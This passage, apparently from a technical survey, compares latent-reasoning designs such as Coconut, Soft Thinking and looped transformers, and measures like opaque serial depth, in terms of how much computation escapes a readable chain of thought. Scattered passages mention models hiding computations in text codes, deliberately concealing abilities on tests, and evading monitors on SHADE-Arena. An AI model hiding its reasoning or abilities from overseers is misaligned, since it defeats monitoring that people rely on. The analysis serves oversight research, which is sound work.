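A different experiment by Wang and colleagues bears more directly on this, although they ran it for another purpose. Servers sometimes have to rebuild a cache from stored text, for example when a user returns to an old conversation. With latent feedback, the exact cache depends on hidden states that the text does not record. The researchers tried to rebuild the caches for four answers to MATH-500 problems, averaging 420 tokens, using a few parallel passes over the finished text. Three passes brought the caches within about 1.2% of the original values, and the rebuilt caches gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions.

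Three passes through this 24-layer model amount to 72 layers. If the model had been carrying a long calculation from token to token in hidden form, a computation that shallow could not have reproduced its states. On these four problems, the long chains of dependence therefore still ran through the written words, and the hidden channel mostly gave the lower layers more information about the last few tokens. This is the best available evidence about what such a model does while it writes, but it covers only four answers from a small model, and a few tokens could have had longer hidden chains despite the high average.

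This is unsurprising given how the model was trained. The architecture allows a chain of hidden states of any length, but training uses only three passes, so a state can influence the inputs at only the next two positions. Training therefore never directly rewards the model for storing something it will need twenty tokens later.

Models with more demanding training do use long chains. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose upper layers form a recurrent decoder that feeds its state forward at every token. The paper tests five ways of dividing eight layers between this decoder and an ordinary parallel part, all trained on strings of at most 40 binary digits. Two of these versions were 100% accurate at determining whether a string of 256 digits had an odd number of 1s, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer performed at chance. On a task that requires tracking five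 objects through a series of swaps, the recurrent model was right 97% of the time at eight times its training length, and the transformer less than 1%. Removing the feedback reduced the recurrent model to chance on both tasks. Updating the feedback only every fourth token cut accuracy on 64 swaps from 100% to 20%.

The puzzles have a simple rule at each step, and the model reads the moves from its input instead of planning them. But unlike the comparison of trace lengths, the ablation shows that the hidden channel itself carries the result here, over hundreds of tokens, and that none of it has to appear as text.

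As with shared caches, whether a general language model would learn to do the same probably depends on reinforcement learning. This training usually reruns the model on its finished solutions, and with latent feedback an exact rerun has to go token by token. Wang and colleagues sketch two faster options. One reuses the hidden states recorded during writing and treats them as fixed, so no training signal passes through them. The other recomputes them in a few parallel passes, so the signal reaches back only a few tokens. Either option would limit how directly training could teach the model to keep long calculations in its hidden states.

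Neither rules it out, since a reward for correct answers reinforces whatever the model did to reach them, including storing useful information in its hidden state. Wang and colleagues expect that training a model on text it wrote with the feedback on might preserve the shorter reasoning that instruction tuning now removes, but they leave that experiment to future work.

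## Replacing written reasoning with hidden vectors

A model with latent feedback still writes a token at every step. Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, writes no tokens while it reasons and passes only hidden vectors from one step to the next. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues developed Coconut at Meta and described it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Many later attempts to do without written reasoning build on their design.

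### Coconut's two modes

In text mode, Coconut works like any transformer. A special marker after the question switches it to latent mode. The model then takes the top-layer hidden state at each position and uses it as the input to the bottom layer at the next position, where the embedding of a sampled token would normally go. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought. If latent mode begins at position $i$ and ends at position $j$, the bottom layer receives

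$$e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\; h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{j-1},\; e(x_j), \dots$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$ and $h$ is a top-layer state. A second marker at position $j$ switches the model back to text for the answer. The researchers usually fixed the number of thoughts in advance, though a small classifier that decided when to stop worked about as well.

With Coconut, the toy model needs three passes for the twelve-step calculation, as it does with latent feedback, but it writes nothing before the answer, not even dots. Each additional thought adds four layers to the hidden chain, so the developer can make the chain as long as they like.

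Nobody knows what the correct vector for a thought would be, so there is no target to train on directly. Hao and colleagues instead start with written solutions and remove them in stages. The model first learns to write out every step. At stage $k$, the researchers delete the first $k$ steps and put one or two continuous thoughts in place of each. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimizes at this stage as

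$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p\left(S^{(k+1 \dots M)} \mid h_k, x\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $S^{(k+1 \dots M)}$ is the written solution from step $k+1$ to the last step $M$, and $h_k$ is the latent state. The loss is low when this state helps the model predict the rest of the solution. Hao and colleagues point out that the loss does not reward the state for preserving the deleted words, so a thought need not translate the step it replaced.

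The training signal also flows back through the continuous thoughts, so training can adjust one pass's output to suit the next. In an ordinary model, sampling a token interrupts that signal. Redwood Research considers this kind of training an especially likely way for a model's intermediate steps to lose any meaning a person could follow. It is also slow, because training with $n$ thoughts takes $n+1$ passes, run one after another, as one would expect from Mozer and colleagues' argument about parallel training.

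### What the GPT-2 experiments found

Hao and colleagues ran all their experiments on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They used the GSM8K word problems and two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. They built ProsQA from statements that link invented concepts such as "grimpus" and "rorpus". The model has to find a chain of statements that connects two of these concepts and avoid many dead ends. Coconut used six continuous thoughts on each dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of generated tokens, including Coconut's thoughts, in brackets.

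| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Answer only | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 (8.2) | 52.4 (9.0) | 76.1 (14.2) |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 (2.2) | 100.0 (3.0) | 96.6 (8.2) |
| Same stages, nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6 (2.3) | 99.9 (3.0) | 95.5 (8.2) |

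On GSM8K, continuous thoughts improve accuracy about two-thirds as much as written reasoning does. Pause tokens, which add positions without feeding any hidden state back, score ten points lower than continuous thoughts after the same staged training, so feeding the hidden state back accounts for part of the improvement. Accuracy also rose as Hao and colleagues increased the number of continuous thoughts per written step from zero to one and then two.

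The most striking result is 97.0% on ProsQA with hidden vectors, compared with 77.5% with written reasoning. Nearly all of this gain comes from the staged training rather than the hidden chains. The model with pause tokens does equally well within the error margins, and the model with nothing in place of the deleted steps comes close. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on these puzzles.

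This weakens Hao and colleagues' best-known claim, that continuous thoughts let a model explore several paths at once. They stopped the model after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words, and measured the probability of each possible next concept. In one puzzle, "lempus" led with a probability of 0.33 after the first thought. After the second, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. They compare this to breadth-first search, which follows all branches one level at a time. The probabilities show that the model had not committed to the "lempus" branch. But a model without continuous thoughts solves almost as many puzzles, so the high accuracy doesn't depend on holding several branches in one thought.

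### The gap widens in larger models

If hidden vectors are such a rich medium, larger models might be expected to make better use of them. So far, the opposite has mostly happened. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, bring together GSM8K scores for three model sizes, some from their own runs and some from earlier papers:

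| Method | GPT-2, 124M | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Answer only | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| Coconut | 36.6 | 33.2 | not tested |
| CODI | 42.0 | 52.7 | 60.8 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| KaVa | not tested | 56.5 | 65.7 |

In the model with 1 billion parameters, Coconut scores 25 points below written reasoning and less than five points above answering directly. Later methods guide the hidden vectors more during training. CODI trains one of the model's hidden states to match that of a model that writes its reasoning. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that recovers the written step from each hidden vector, and KaVa trains the vectors to match a compressed version of the written-reasoning model's key-value cache. These methods do much better than Coconut, but CODI with SIM-CoT, which matches written reasoning in GPT-2,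 falls nine points behind it at 3 billion parameters.

SIM-CoT attributes Coconut's failure to its thought vectors becoming too alike in meaning as their number grows, which makes training collapse. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters usually use the same table of vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the top, so a top-layer state already resembles an input. Larger models usually have two separate tables, so a top-layer state fed to the bottom layer is a kind of input the model has never received. That may well be an obstacle for larger models, but it can't explain why Coconut does so badly at 1 billion parameters.

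Words may also be better than vectors for exact work. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* notes that choosing a token commits the model to one path, which risks an early mistake but makes precise computation possible. A model that writes "40" passes on exactly 40, while a small error in a vector can carry over into the next pass.

### Mixtures of words

Zhang and colleagues avoid the mismatch by building the next input out of ordinary token embeddings. Their method, Soft Thinking, needs no training. While the model reasons, it skips the random choice of a token and feeds back an average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

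$$\tilde e_{\text{next}} = \sum_{k=1}^{|V|} p[k]\, e(k)$$

If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.4 times the vector for "multiply". The software discards unlikely tokens before computing this mixture. The model continues until the most probable token is the one that ends the reasoning, and then it writes its answer normally. Because the model was never trained on mixtures, it may start repeating itself if it reasons this way for too long. Zhang and colleagues therefore also end the reasoning once the model has given a single token a very high probability at each of several steps in a row.

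They argue that a mixture lets the model follow many lines of reasoning at once. To get the exact probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$, one would have to run the model on every possible first token $t$ and average the results, then do the same for every second token, and so on. Soft Thinking averages the tokens first and runs the model once:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\,p(y \mid x, t)\,\big] \;\approx\; p\big(y \mid x, \mathbb{E}[t]\big)$$

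Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by the model's probabilities for $t$. The two sides are equal if the model's output changes in proportion to its input. A transformer contains many nonlinear functions, so only experiments can show how good the approximation is.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that a model given a mixture of tokens mostly follows the most probable one and makes poor use of the rest. They ran QwQ-32B on competition problems and collected nearly a million reasoning steps. At each step they compared the model's next prediction after the mixture with its prediction after only the most probable token in the mixture. The two were nearly identical in most cases, while predictions after the second most probable token were often completely different from those after the mixture.

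They also examined the network's layers at points where the top two tokens led to different continuations, weighting them 0.6 and 0.4. Words that would follow either token appeared in the first two or three layers. In deeper layers, the words that would follow the first token dominated and the others faded. The model therefore starts on both paths but drops one before the end of a single pass.

The two teams also disagree about whether the method helps. Zhang and colleagues report that it raised QwQ-32B's average on four benchmarks from 83.8% to 86.3% with 12% fewer tokens. Wu and colleagues used the same software on eight benchmarks and found that three 32-billion-parameter models scored 2 to 6 points lower than with ordinary sampled text. For one model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, both teams report 72.1% for written reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues report 76.7% for Soft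 Thinking and Wu and colleagues report 62.0%. The exam has only 30 problems, and Wu and colleagues do not mention the rule that stops a confident model early, which may account for part of the difference. Still, Wu and colleagues' broader comparison is a good reason to doubt that mixtures help by themselves.

Wu and colleagues report that adding random noise to the probabilities before mixing fixes the problem and gives better results than both plain Soft Thinking and written reasoning. With the noise, a less likely token sometimes dominates the mixture, much as ordinary sampling sometimes picks a less likely token. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to such mixtures and still reports limited expressiveness, which it links to reasoning that degrades or repeats when a mixture is too unlike the model's training data.

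Soft Thinking interferes with monitoring the least of these designs. A monitor can list the most probable token at each step, and Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting text is easy to read. If the model mostly acts on that token, the list is a fairly good record of what it passed forward. But the exact weights in each mixture can carry extra information, and a model trained with mixtures could learn to store results in them without changing the most probable token.

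### New symbols without a human meaning

A model can also stop writing legible reasoning while still producing discrete tokens. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) introduce Abstract Chain-of-Thought, a method that adds 64 new tokens, labelled with letters, to a model's vocabulary and makes it reason with those alone. The model can produce up to 128 of these tokens before it answers in normal text.

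The symbols start with random embeddings, so the model must first learn to use them. Each training example contains a question, a written solution, a string of symbols and an answer. The symbols can attend to the written solution, but the answer can attend only to the question and the symbols, so anything in the written solution that helps with the answer must pass through the hidden states at the symbols' positions. The researchers then remove the written solution, have the model produce symbols from the question alone, and train it on the result. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards strings of symbols that lead to good answers.

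The following results are for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The written version had comparable training with ordinary reasoning. The token counts include the answer.

| Benchmark | Written: score | Written: tokens | Symbols: score | Symbols: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 58.4 | 496 | 60.8 | 225 |
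| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

The first four rows suggest that a model of this size can give up most of its written reasoning with little loss in performance. On AIME, however, if the limit of 128 symbols also applied, more than 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens were ordinary text written after the symbols ended. The model presumably went back to reasoning in words as part of its answer on these hardest problems. Ramji and colleagues also left Qwen3's built-in thinking mode off, so they did not compare the symbols with the strongest written reasoning the model can produce. They expect that short strings of symbols may not be enough for long problems.

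The order of the symbols matters, so the model is evidently not treating them as interchangeable filler. Shuffling them lowered the score on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, and cutting the string off after 32 symbols lowered it to 84.6%. The model still gets most of these problems right with a shuffled or shortened string.

One symbol out of 64 carries six bits, which is far less than a continuous thought and less than an ordinary token, but enough to return a small intermediate result to the bottom layer. In the twelve-step calculation, two symbols could replace the two written results. A monitor would then have a complete record of both symbols but no way to look up what they mean. Redwood Research does not count such symbols as readable steps because they never had a meaning learned from human text, and it treats continuous thoughts and token mixtures the same way. Ramji and colleagues are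 more hopeful and suggest that researchers could study the symbols as a new kind of record.

### Many hidden positions and a few loops

In all of the designs so far, the model produces one hidden step after another. Fan and colleagues propose a looped padded transformer, called LOTUS, that works on all the steps at the same time. It places $K$ blocks of blank positions between the question and the answer, one block for each expected step of the solution. The model then runs its whole stack over these positions $R$ times:

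$$h^{(t)} = f\left(E + h^{(t-1)} \mid C\right)$$

$E$ holds the learned starting vectors for the blank positions, $h^{(t)}$ holds their hidden states after loop $t$, and $C$ is the cached question. After the last loop, one more pass takes the final hidden states as input and begins the answer. The main version has 150 positions, in six blocks of 25, and runs six loops.

During training, each position must predict a specific token of the written solution. For example, the 25 positions of the third block must predict the tokens of the third step. This gives every hidden state a definite target, which Coconut's thoughts lacked, and probably makes the states easier to decode. A second part of the training objective rewards correct answers. After training, the model goes straight from the hidden states to the answer without writing the steps.

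At 3 billion parameters, LOTUS solves 70.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71.5% for written reasoning and 65.7% for the best earlier method. At 1 billion, it solves 57.3%, also about a point behind written reasoning. On three other sets of word problems, the larger model averages 63.9%, slightly above the 62.1% for written reasoning. The reasoning phase takes 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues trained on solutions in full sentences, which take much longer to write, both methods scored about 68% and LOTUS was nearly seven times as fast.

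This is the best evidence that a model above 1 billion parameters can drop its written steps without losing much accuracy, but only on school-level problems. Fan and colleagues chose six blocks because about 99% of GSM8K solutions have six steps or fewer. For longer solutions, the model has to write out the remaining steps. The method also needs written solutions to train on, and nobody has reported results for it on long reasoning or on larger models.

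Their experiments vary the number of positions and loops separately. With six loops, widening each block from one position to 25 raised the score from 49.7% to 70.0%. With 150 positions, going from two loops to six raised it from 14.6% to 70.0%. The two-loop model did far worse than one that answers directly, so part of that rise must reflect failed training with few loops rather than the depth the problems need. In a trained model, going from 6 positions to 300 added only 30 milliseconds, because the hardware processes all positions of a loop in parallel.

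More blocks therefore make the grid wider but no taller. Suppose the four-layer toy model reasons for 6 steps or for 60 before it answers, where a step is one token, thought, mixture, symbol or block. The longest chain of layers that no readable text interrupts is then:

| Design | Readable text while it reasons | 6 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | yes | 4 | 4 |
| Latent feedback | yes | 28 | 244 |
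| Soft Thinking | leading tokens only | 28 | 244 |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | no | 28 | 244 |
| Coconut | no | 28 | 244 |
| LOTUS with six loops | no | 28 | 28 |

With latent feedback, the hidden chain grows with every token, even though the model writes fluent text throughout. The hidden chain in LOTUS stays at seven passes however many blocks it has, although the reader sees nothing before the answer. If a calculation needs 100 dependent steps at one layer each, the toy version of LOTUS can't finish it in its blank positions and has to write part of it down or fail. The toy model with latent feedback could finish it in 25 passes while writing text about something else.

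Whether a model produces text is thus a poor guide to how far it can reason unobserved. On a task short enough to fit into a few loops, LOTUS leaves a monitor less to read than latent feedback does, but latent feedback and Coconut are the greater concern for the long planning that most worries Korbak and colleagues. The hidden chain in LOTUS stays limited only because the model uses its blank positions once per question. If a model inserted a new set after every sentence, each set could read the finished states of the previous one, and the hidden chain would again grow with the length of the text.

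## Measuring how much computation can bypass the text

Counting layers was enough to compare designs built from the same four-layer toy model. It works less well for real models, whose layers contain many operations that depend on one another, and it is unclear whether a normalization step, for example, should count as a separate layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind count elementary operations instead. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is roughly the largest number of operations that must happen in sequence between two points where a person could read what the model is doing.

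### From a circuit to a single number

They treat a model as a circuit, a diagram in which numbers travel along wires between simple operations called gates. A gate may add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller of the two, or apply a function such as tanh to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Engineers can usually wire the same calculation in several ways, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the shallowest:

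$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $f$ is the function that the model computes, $C$ is any circuit that computes it, and $P$ is any path through that circuit. Adding eight numbers takes seven steps one at a time but only three in pairs, so its depth is three, even if a particular program adds them one at a time. The circuit's number of gates must also grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that limit, a table listing the right output for every possible input would make almost any model look shallow.

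The next step is to mark some points in the circuit as readable. In an ordinary language model, these are the input and output tokens. From each readable point, a search runs backwards through the circuit and stops wherever it meets another readable point. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth any of these searches reaches. When an ordinary model writes 1,000 tokens, the circuit for the whole response contains 1,000 copies of the model, but a search from any token reaches earlier tokens after a single forward pass.

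Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The hidden layers use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part | Multiply by weights | Add up the products | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

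The total is 9. The four neurons in a layer run in parallel, so they add depth only when the next layer sums their outputs, which takes two rounds of pairwise addition. Using eight neurons in each hidden layer would raise the total to 11, and adding a third hidden layer of four neurons instead would raise it to 13. Width therefore adds little to the depth of a large network, which grows mainly with the number of layers.

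### The bounds for Gemma 3

Nobody can search all possible circuits for a real model, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. In the formulas, $T$ is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
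| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

The length of the text has little effect on the bound. In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend to only 512 tokens, and the other four each add $2\log_2 T$ to the bound, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. Increasing $T$ from 1,024 to 32,768 raises the bound by 40.

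They also released a program that computes a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. Its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, mostly because it misses chances to merge operations. It doesn't need a trained model, so a developer can check a design before training it. They applied it to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The program gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth. The comparison is loose because their example has 28 layers and a 512-token text, while the Gemma model has 48 layers and a 128,000-token text.

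### Redwood Research's rules for what counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points are readable. They suggest testing whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those points, or looking at what training rewarded, such as imitating human writing.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into fixed rules. They wrote the paper at Redwood Research and call their version NLS depth, for depth between "natural-language-rooted" points. A point in the circuit qualifies if it meets three conditions:

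1. Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
2. The model has not gained any outputs beyond that material, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning.
3. Nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as a different kind of data.

Coconut's continuous thoughts and the 64 new symbols of Abstract Chain-of-Thought break the second rule. With latent feedback, the written tokens still qualify, but the hidden state bypasses them. Without the third rule, a developer could translate each hidden state into a few paragraphs, translate those back into a hidden state for the next pass, and claim that every step goes through English. But if training rewards an exact translation, the words may become an arbitrary code for the hidden state.

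Garbled text still counts as readable under these rules. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's chain of thought into a mixture of languages and private shorthand that no one can follow, its NLS depth stays the same, because the tokens began with ordinary meanings and the developer added no new outputs. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately. They want a number that a company can calculate before training from the architecture, the training plan and the way it intends to run the model, and nobody can predict at that stage how legible the text will be. Redwood Research also worries that a legibility requirement would push companies to train the text to look like clean English, which could make it less honest. NLS depth therefore measures how far a model can compute before it has to write something down, whether or not anyone can understand what it writes.

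Redwood's circuits also use more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. One gate can do several small operations at once, or add four 16-bit numbers. These gates lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, so figures from the two methods are not comparable.

### One model in five designs

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

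$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

The brackets around the logarithms mean rounding up. Each layer contains several large sums that have to be computed one after another. Four of them run over the width of the model or a small multiple of it, and one runs over the text, when attention adds up the values from earlier positions. The constant 17 covers the comparison of queries with keys, the extra width of the feedforward block and small operations. For Gemma 3 1B the formula gives 1,976, close to the careful count.

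For a model with 60 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore has a depth of $52 + 17 + 17 = 86$, and one forward pass has a depth of $60 \times 86 = 5{,}160$. Doubling the width would add 240 to this total and doubling the text length would add 60, while doubling the number of layers would double the total. Within one family of designs, then, counting layers gives nearly the same ranking as counting gates.

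If the model writes 1,000 reasoning tokens and then the first token of its answer, it makes 1,001 passes. In the standard model, every hidden path ends at a written token, so the longest is 60 layers, however many tokens the model writes.

If the model runs its whole stack four times per token and keeps a separate cache for each loop, the longest hidden path is $4 \times 60 = 240$ layers. This path also ends at each token, because later loops never feed into earlier ones.

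Suppose instead that the first loop reads the last loop's cache. As with Ouro's shared cache, each new token then adds three loops to the path, which here means 180 layers:

$$240 + 1{,}000 \times 180 = 180{,}240$$

With latent feedback, the top state of one pass enters the bottom of the next, so the passes join end to end and form a path $1{,}001 \times 60 = 60{,}060$ layers long. Continuous thoughts make the same connection but leave out the token, so their path is the same length.

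| Design | Longest hidden path, in layers | NLS depth, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 60 | 5,160 |
| Four loops, separate caches | 240 | 20,640 |
| Latent feedback | 60,060 | 5.2 million |
| Continuous thoughts | 60,060 | 5.2 million |
| Four loops, first loop reads the last loop's cache | 180,240 | 15.5 million |

The two looped models run the same number of layers per token and differ only in what they cache, yet one model's path is about 750 times as long as the other's. The gap would widen with a longer response, because only the designs in the last three rows have paths that grow in proportion to the text's length.

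These jumps are large compared with the usual growth in depth. Redwood Research finds that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth would double every three to four years. At that rate, going from one loop to four increases depth as much as about seven years of ordinary growth would, and adding latent feedback to a response of 1,000 tokens increases it as much as more than thirty years would. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000.

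### Two bounds for recurrent layers

The two groups appear to disagree about recurrent layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that depth grows at most in proportion to $(L + T)\log D$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $D$ is the width of the model. $L$ counts the steps up through the layers, $T$ counts the steps to the right across the tokens, and each step takes about $\log D$ operations. For the 60-layer model, this allows 1,060 steps over the reasoning tokens and 131,132 over a full text of 131,072 tokens. Sheffield and colleagues say that Mamba and DeltaNet are only moderately deeper than a transformer, because the extra depth grows with the logarithm of the text length for Mamba and with a power of that logarithm for DeltaNet.

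Both statements are upper bounds on a minimum, so both can be true. The larger bound comes from applying updates one after another, which works for any recurrent layer. Linear updates can also be combined in pairs, which takes only 17 rounds for 131,072 updates and gives the smaller bound. A model's depth is that of its shallowest circuit, so the smaller bound applies to Mamba and DeltaNet, whose updates are linear.

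By a rough count, combining two Mamba updates takes about two gates per round, or 34 for the full text. DeltaNet has to multiply matrices in each round, which takes about eight gates with keys of 128 numbers, or 136 for the full text. A DeltaNet layer could be more than twice as deep as the standard layer, which has a depth of 86 gates. A classic recurrent layer with a state of 8,192 numbers needs about 14 gates per update and has no known shortcut, so the full text takes 1.8 million.

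### The same total depth, with less of it passing through text

Wang and colleagues write that latent feedback adds no asymptotic depth when their full-bandwidth transformer generates text: $T$ tokens take a depth of $O(TL)$ with or without it. But Sheffield and colleagues single out the same design as one that could increase depth enormously.

The measurements differ because Wang and colleagues count every path, including those that run through written tokens. The standard 60-layer model has to wait for each token before it can start the next pass, so its 1,001 passes already form a chain of 60,060 layers, with a written token every 60 layers. Latent feedback doesn't change the total length, but it adds a second connection between passes that avoids the tokens. The longest stretch without readable text therefore grows from 60 layers to 60,060.

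Brown-Cohen and colleagues want models to have high total depth, so that they can solve hard problems, and low opaque depth, so that people can follow their reasoning. A standard transformer with a long chain of thought has both properties.

Occasionally switching off the feedback would not restore the old limit. If a developer did this for one token in fifty, that token's layers would still read cached states shaped by earlier feedback, and the path would lose only about one pass in fifty. To cut the path, the developer would also have to rebuild the cache from the written text alone.

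### Capacity and use

One objection is that depth measures what a model could do without text, while someone monitoring the model needs to know what it does. For example, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the cache of a model with latent feedback whose answers contained hidden paths of about 10,000 layers on average. Three parallel passes, or 72 layers, nearly reproduced the model's states.

If three passes, as in that experiment, gave the same next token on every possible input, a circuit of about 72 layers would compute the same function, and by definition the model's true opaque depth would be no greater than that. Sheffield and colleagues accept circuits that differ from the model in rounding, as long as the difference doesn't materially change its behaviour. The experiment's four answers aren't enough to show that this holds for all inputs. Still, the table's figures for latent feedback and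 shared caches are upper bounds, and nobody has shown that trained models come close to them.

Redwood Research replies that direct measurement also has problems. Researchers can test how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning, but a low score may mean that it didn't try or that it deliberately hid its ability. If they train it heavily on the test tasks, they may teach it new abilities. They also can't run the test until the model exists, and by then the company has already paid for it. Redwood Research therefore proposes using depth to complement such tests, not replace them.

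Some evidence links a model's depth to how much it can do without written reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cites experiments on how long a task models can do without such reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. Having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of that time. The experiments had several confounders, and according to the essay, extra loops would probably help less than extra layers. The essay also cites Joey Yudelson's rough calculation that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test in which models try to complete a hidden task without being caught. If both estimates are about right, the ability to work without written reasoning grows much faster with depth than the ability to evade monitors.

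Depth can also count operations that could not support any reasoning. Each of the 61 layers in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, runs two normalization routines that repeat simple steps many times. Each routine takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, but it adds 100 to the depth. Across all layers, the routines add 12,200, more than twice the depth of the entire 60-layer model above. Redwood Research concedes that this is a flaw in its definition and suggests that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of arithmetic on it. Until such a measure exists, interpreting a high depth requires checking which operations produce it.

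### Narrow channels and large groups

Depth doesn't measure how much information each step passes to the next. In the 60-layer model, a chain of 1,000 steps is 60,060 layers deep whether each step passes on a continuous thought of 131,072 bits or a six-bit symbol, although the symbols leave far less room for a complicated plan.

Redwood Research considered a rule that treats any sufficiently narrow channel as readable, whatever passes through it. This would remove the need for judgements about training, but it would rate six-bit symbols as no more opaque than English, when they plainly are more opaque. One argument for the rule is that designs like Coconut may start to outperform written reasoning at a smaller training scale than new symbols would, and are therefore more urgent. But the rule is also easy to get around, because a single pass could compute thousands of bits and store them in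 the cache for later passes to print a few at a time.

The measure also omits the amount of parallel work. This is partly intentional, because parallel work can't replace a long chain of dependent steps. The omission matters more when many copies of a model work together. A thousand agents exchanging hidden states could share far more hidden computation than one agent has, possibly with little increase in depth. For this reason, Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total arithmetic in any group of models that communicate without readable tokens.

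### Disagreements about what is readable

The result can change by a factor of a thousand depending on what counts as readable. Soft Thinking, for example, feeds a weighted mixture of token embeddings back into the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these mixtures as readable, since they consist of ordinary tokens, the model has had no new training, and Wu and colleagues found that the model mostly follows the leading token. Sheffield and colleagues count them as unreadable, because pretraining never included such mixtures and they have no counterpart in natural language. If the 60-layer model reasons this way for 1,000 steps, its hidden path is 60 layers by the first standard and 60,060 by the second.

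Intermediate text can be readable and still explain little of a model's reasoning. Text diffusion models write a whole draft at once and revise it over several rounds. If only tokens pass from one round to the next, both groups treat each draft as readable, so 20 rounds have the same opaque depth as one. But if one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next contains "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model changed its answer but has to guess why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought often lays out the reasoning itself, and that their measure does not capture this advantage.

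Ordinary words can also carry a hidden code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a transformer could hide a computation in its text so well that no observer would detect it. Rewording the reasoning while keeping its meaning can test for this, because a model that depends on a code in the exact wording should then perform worse. Redwood Research wants companies to run this test but leaves it out of the definition because it can be run only after training. Redwood also notes that rewording can lower performance even without a hidden code, for example by removing words that express doubt.

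None of this weakens the main comparison much. The two groups agree about written tokens, and both treat continuous thoughts as unreadable if training shaped them only to be useful. The hard cases are mostly mixtures and new kinds of draft, for which honest reporting would include both figures.

### How low a bound has to be

Even if everyone accepts the count, it remains unclear how much hidden depth is too much. The essay on Astra sets out two very different views.

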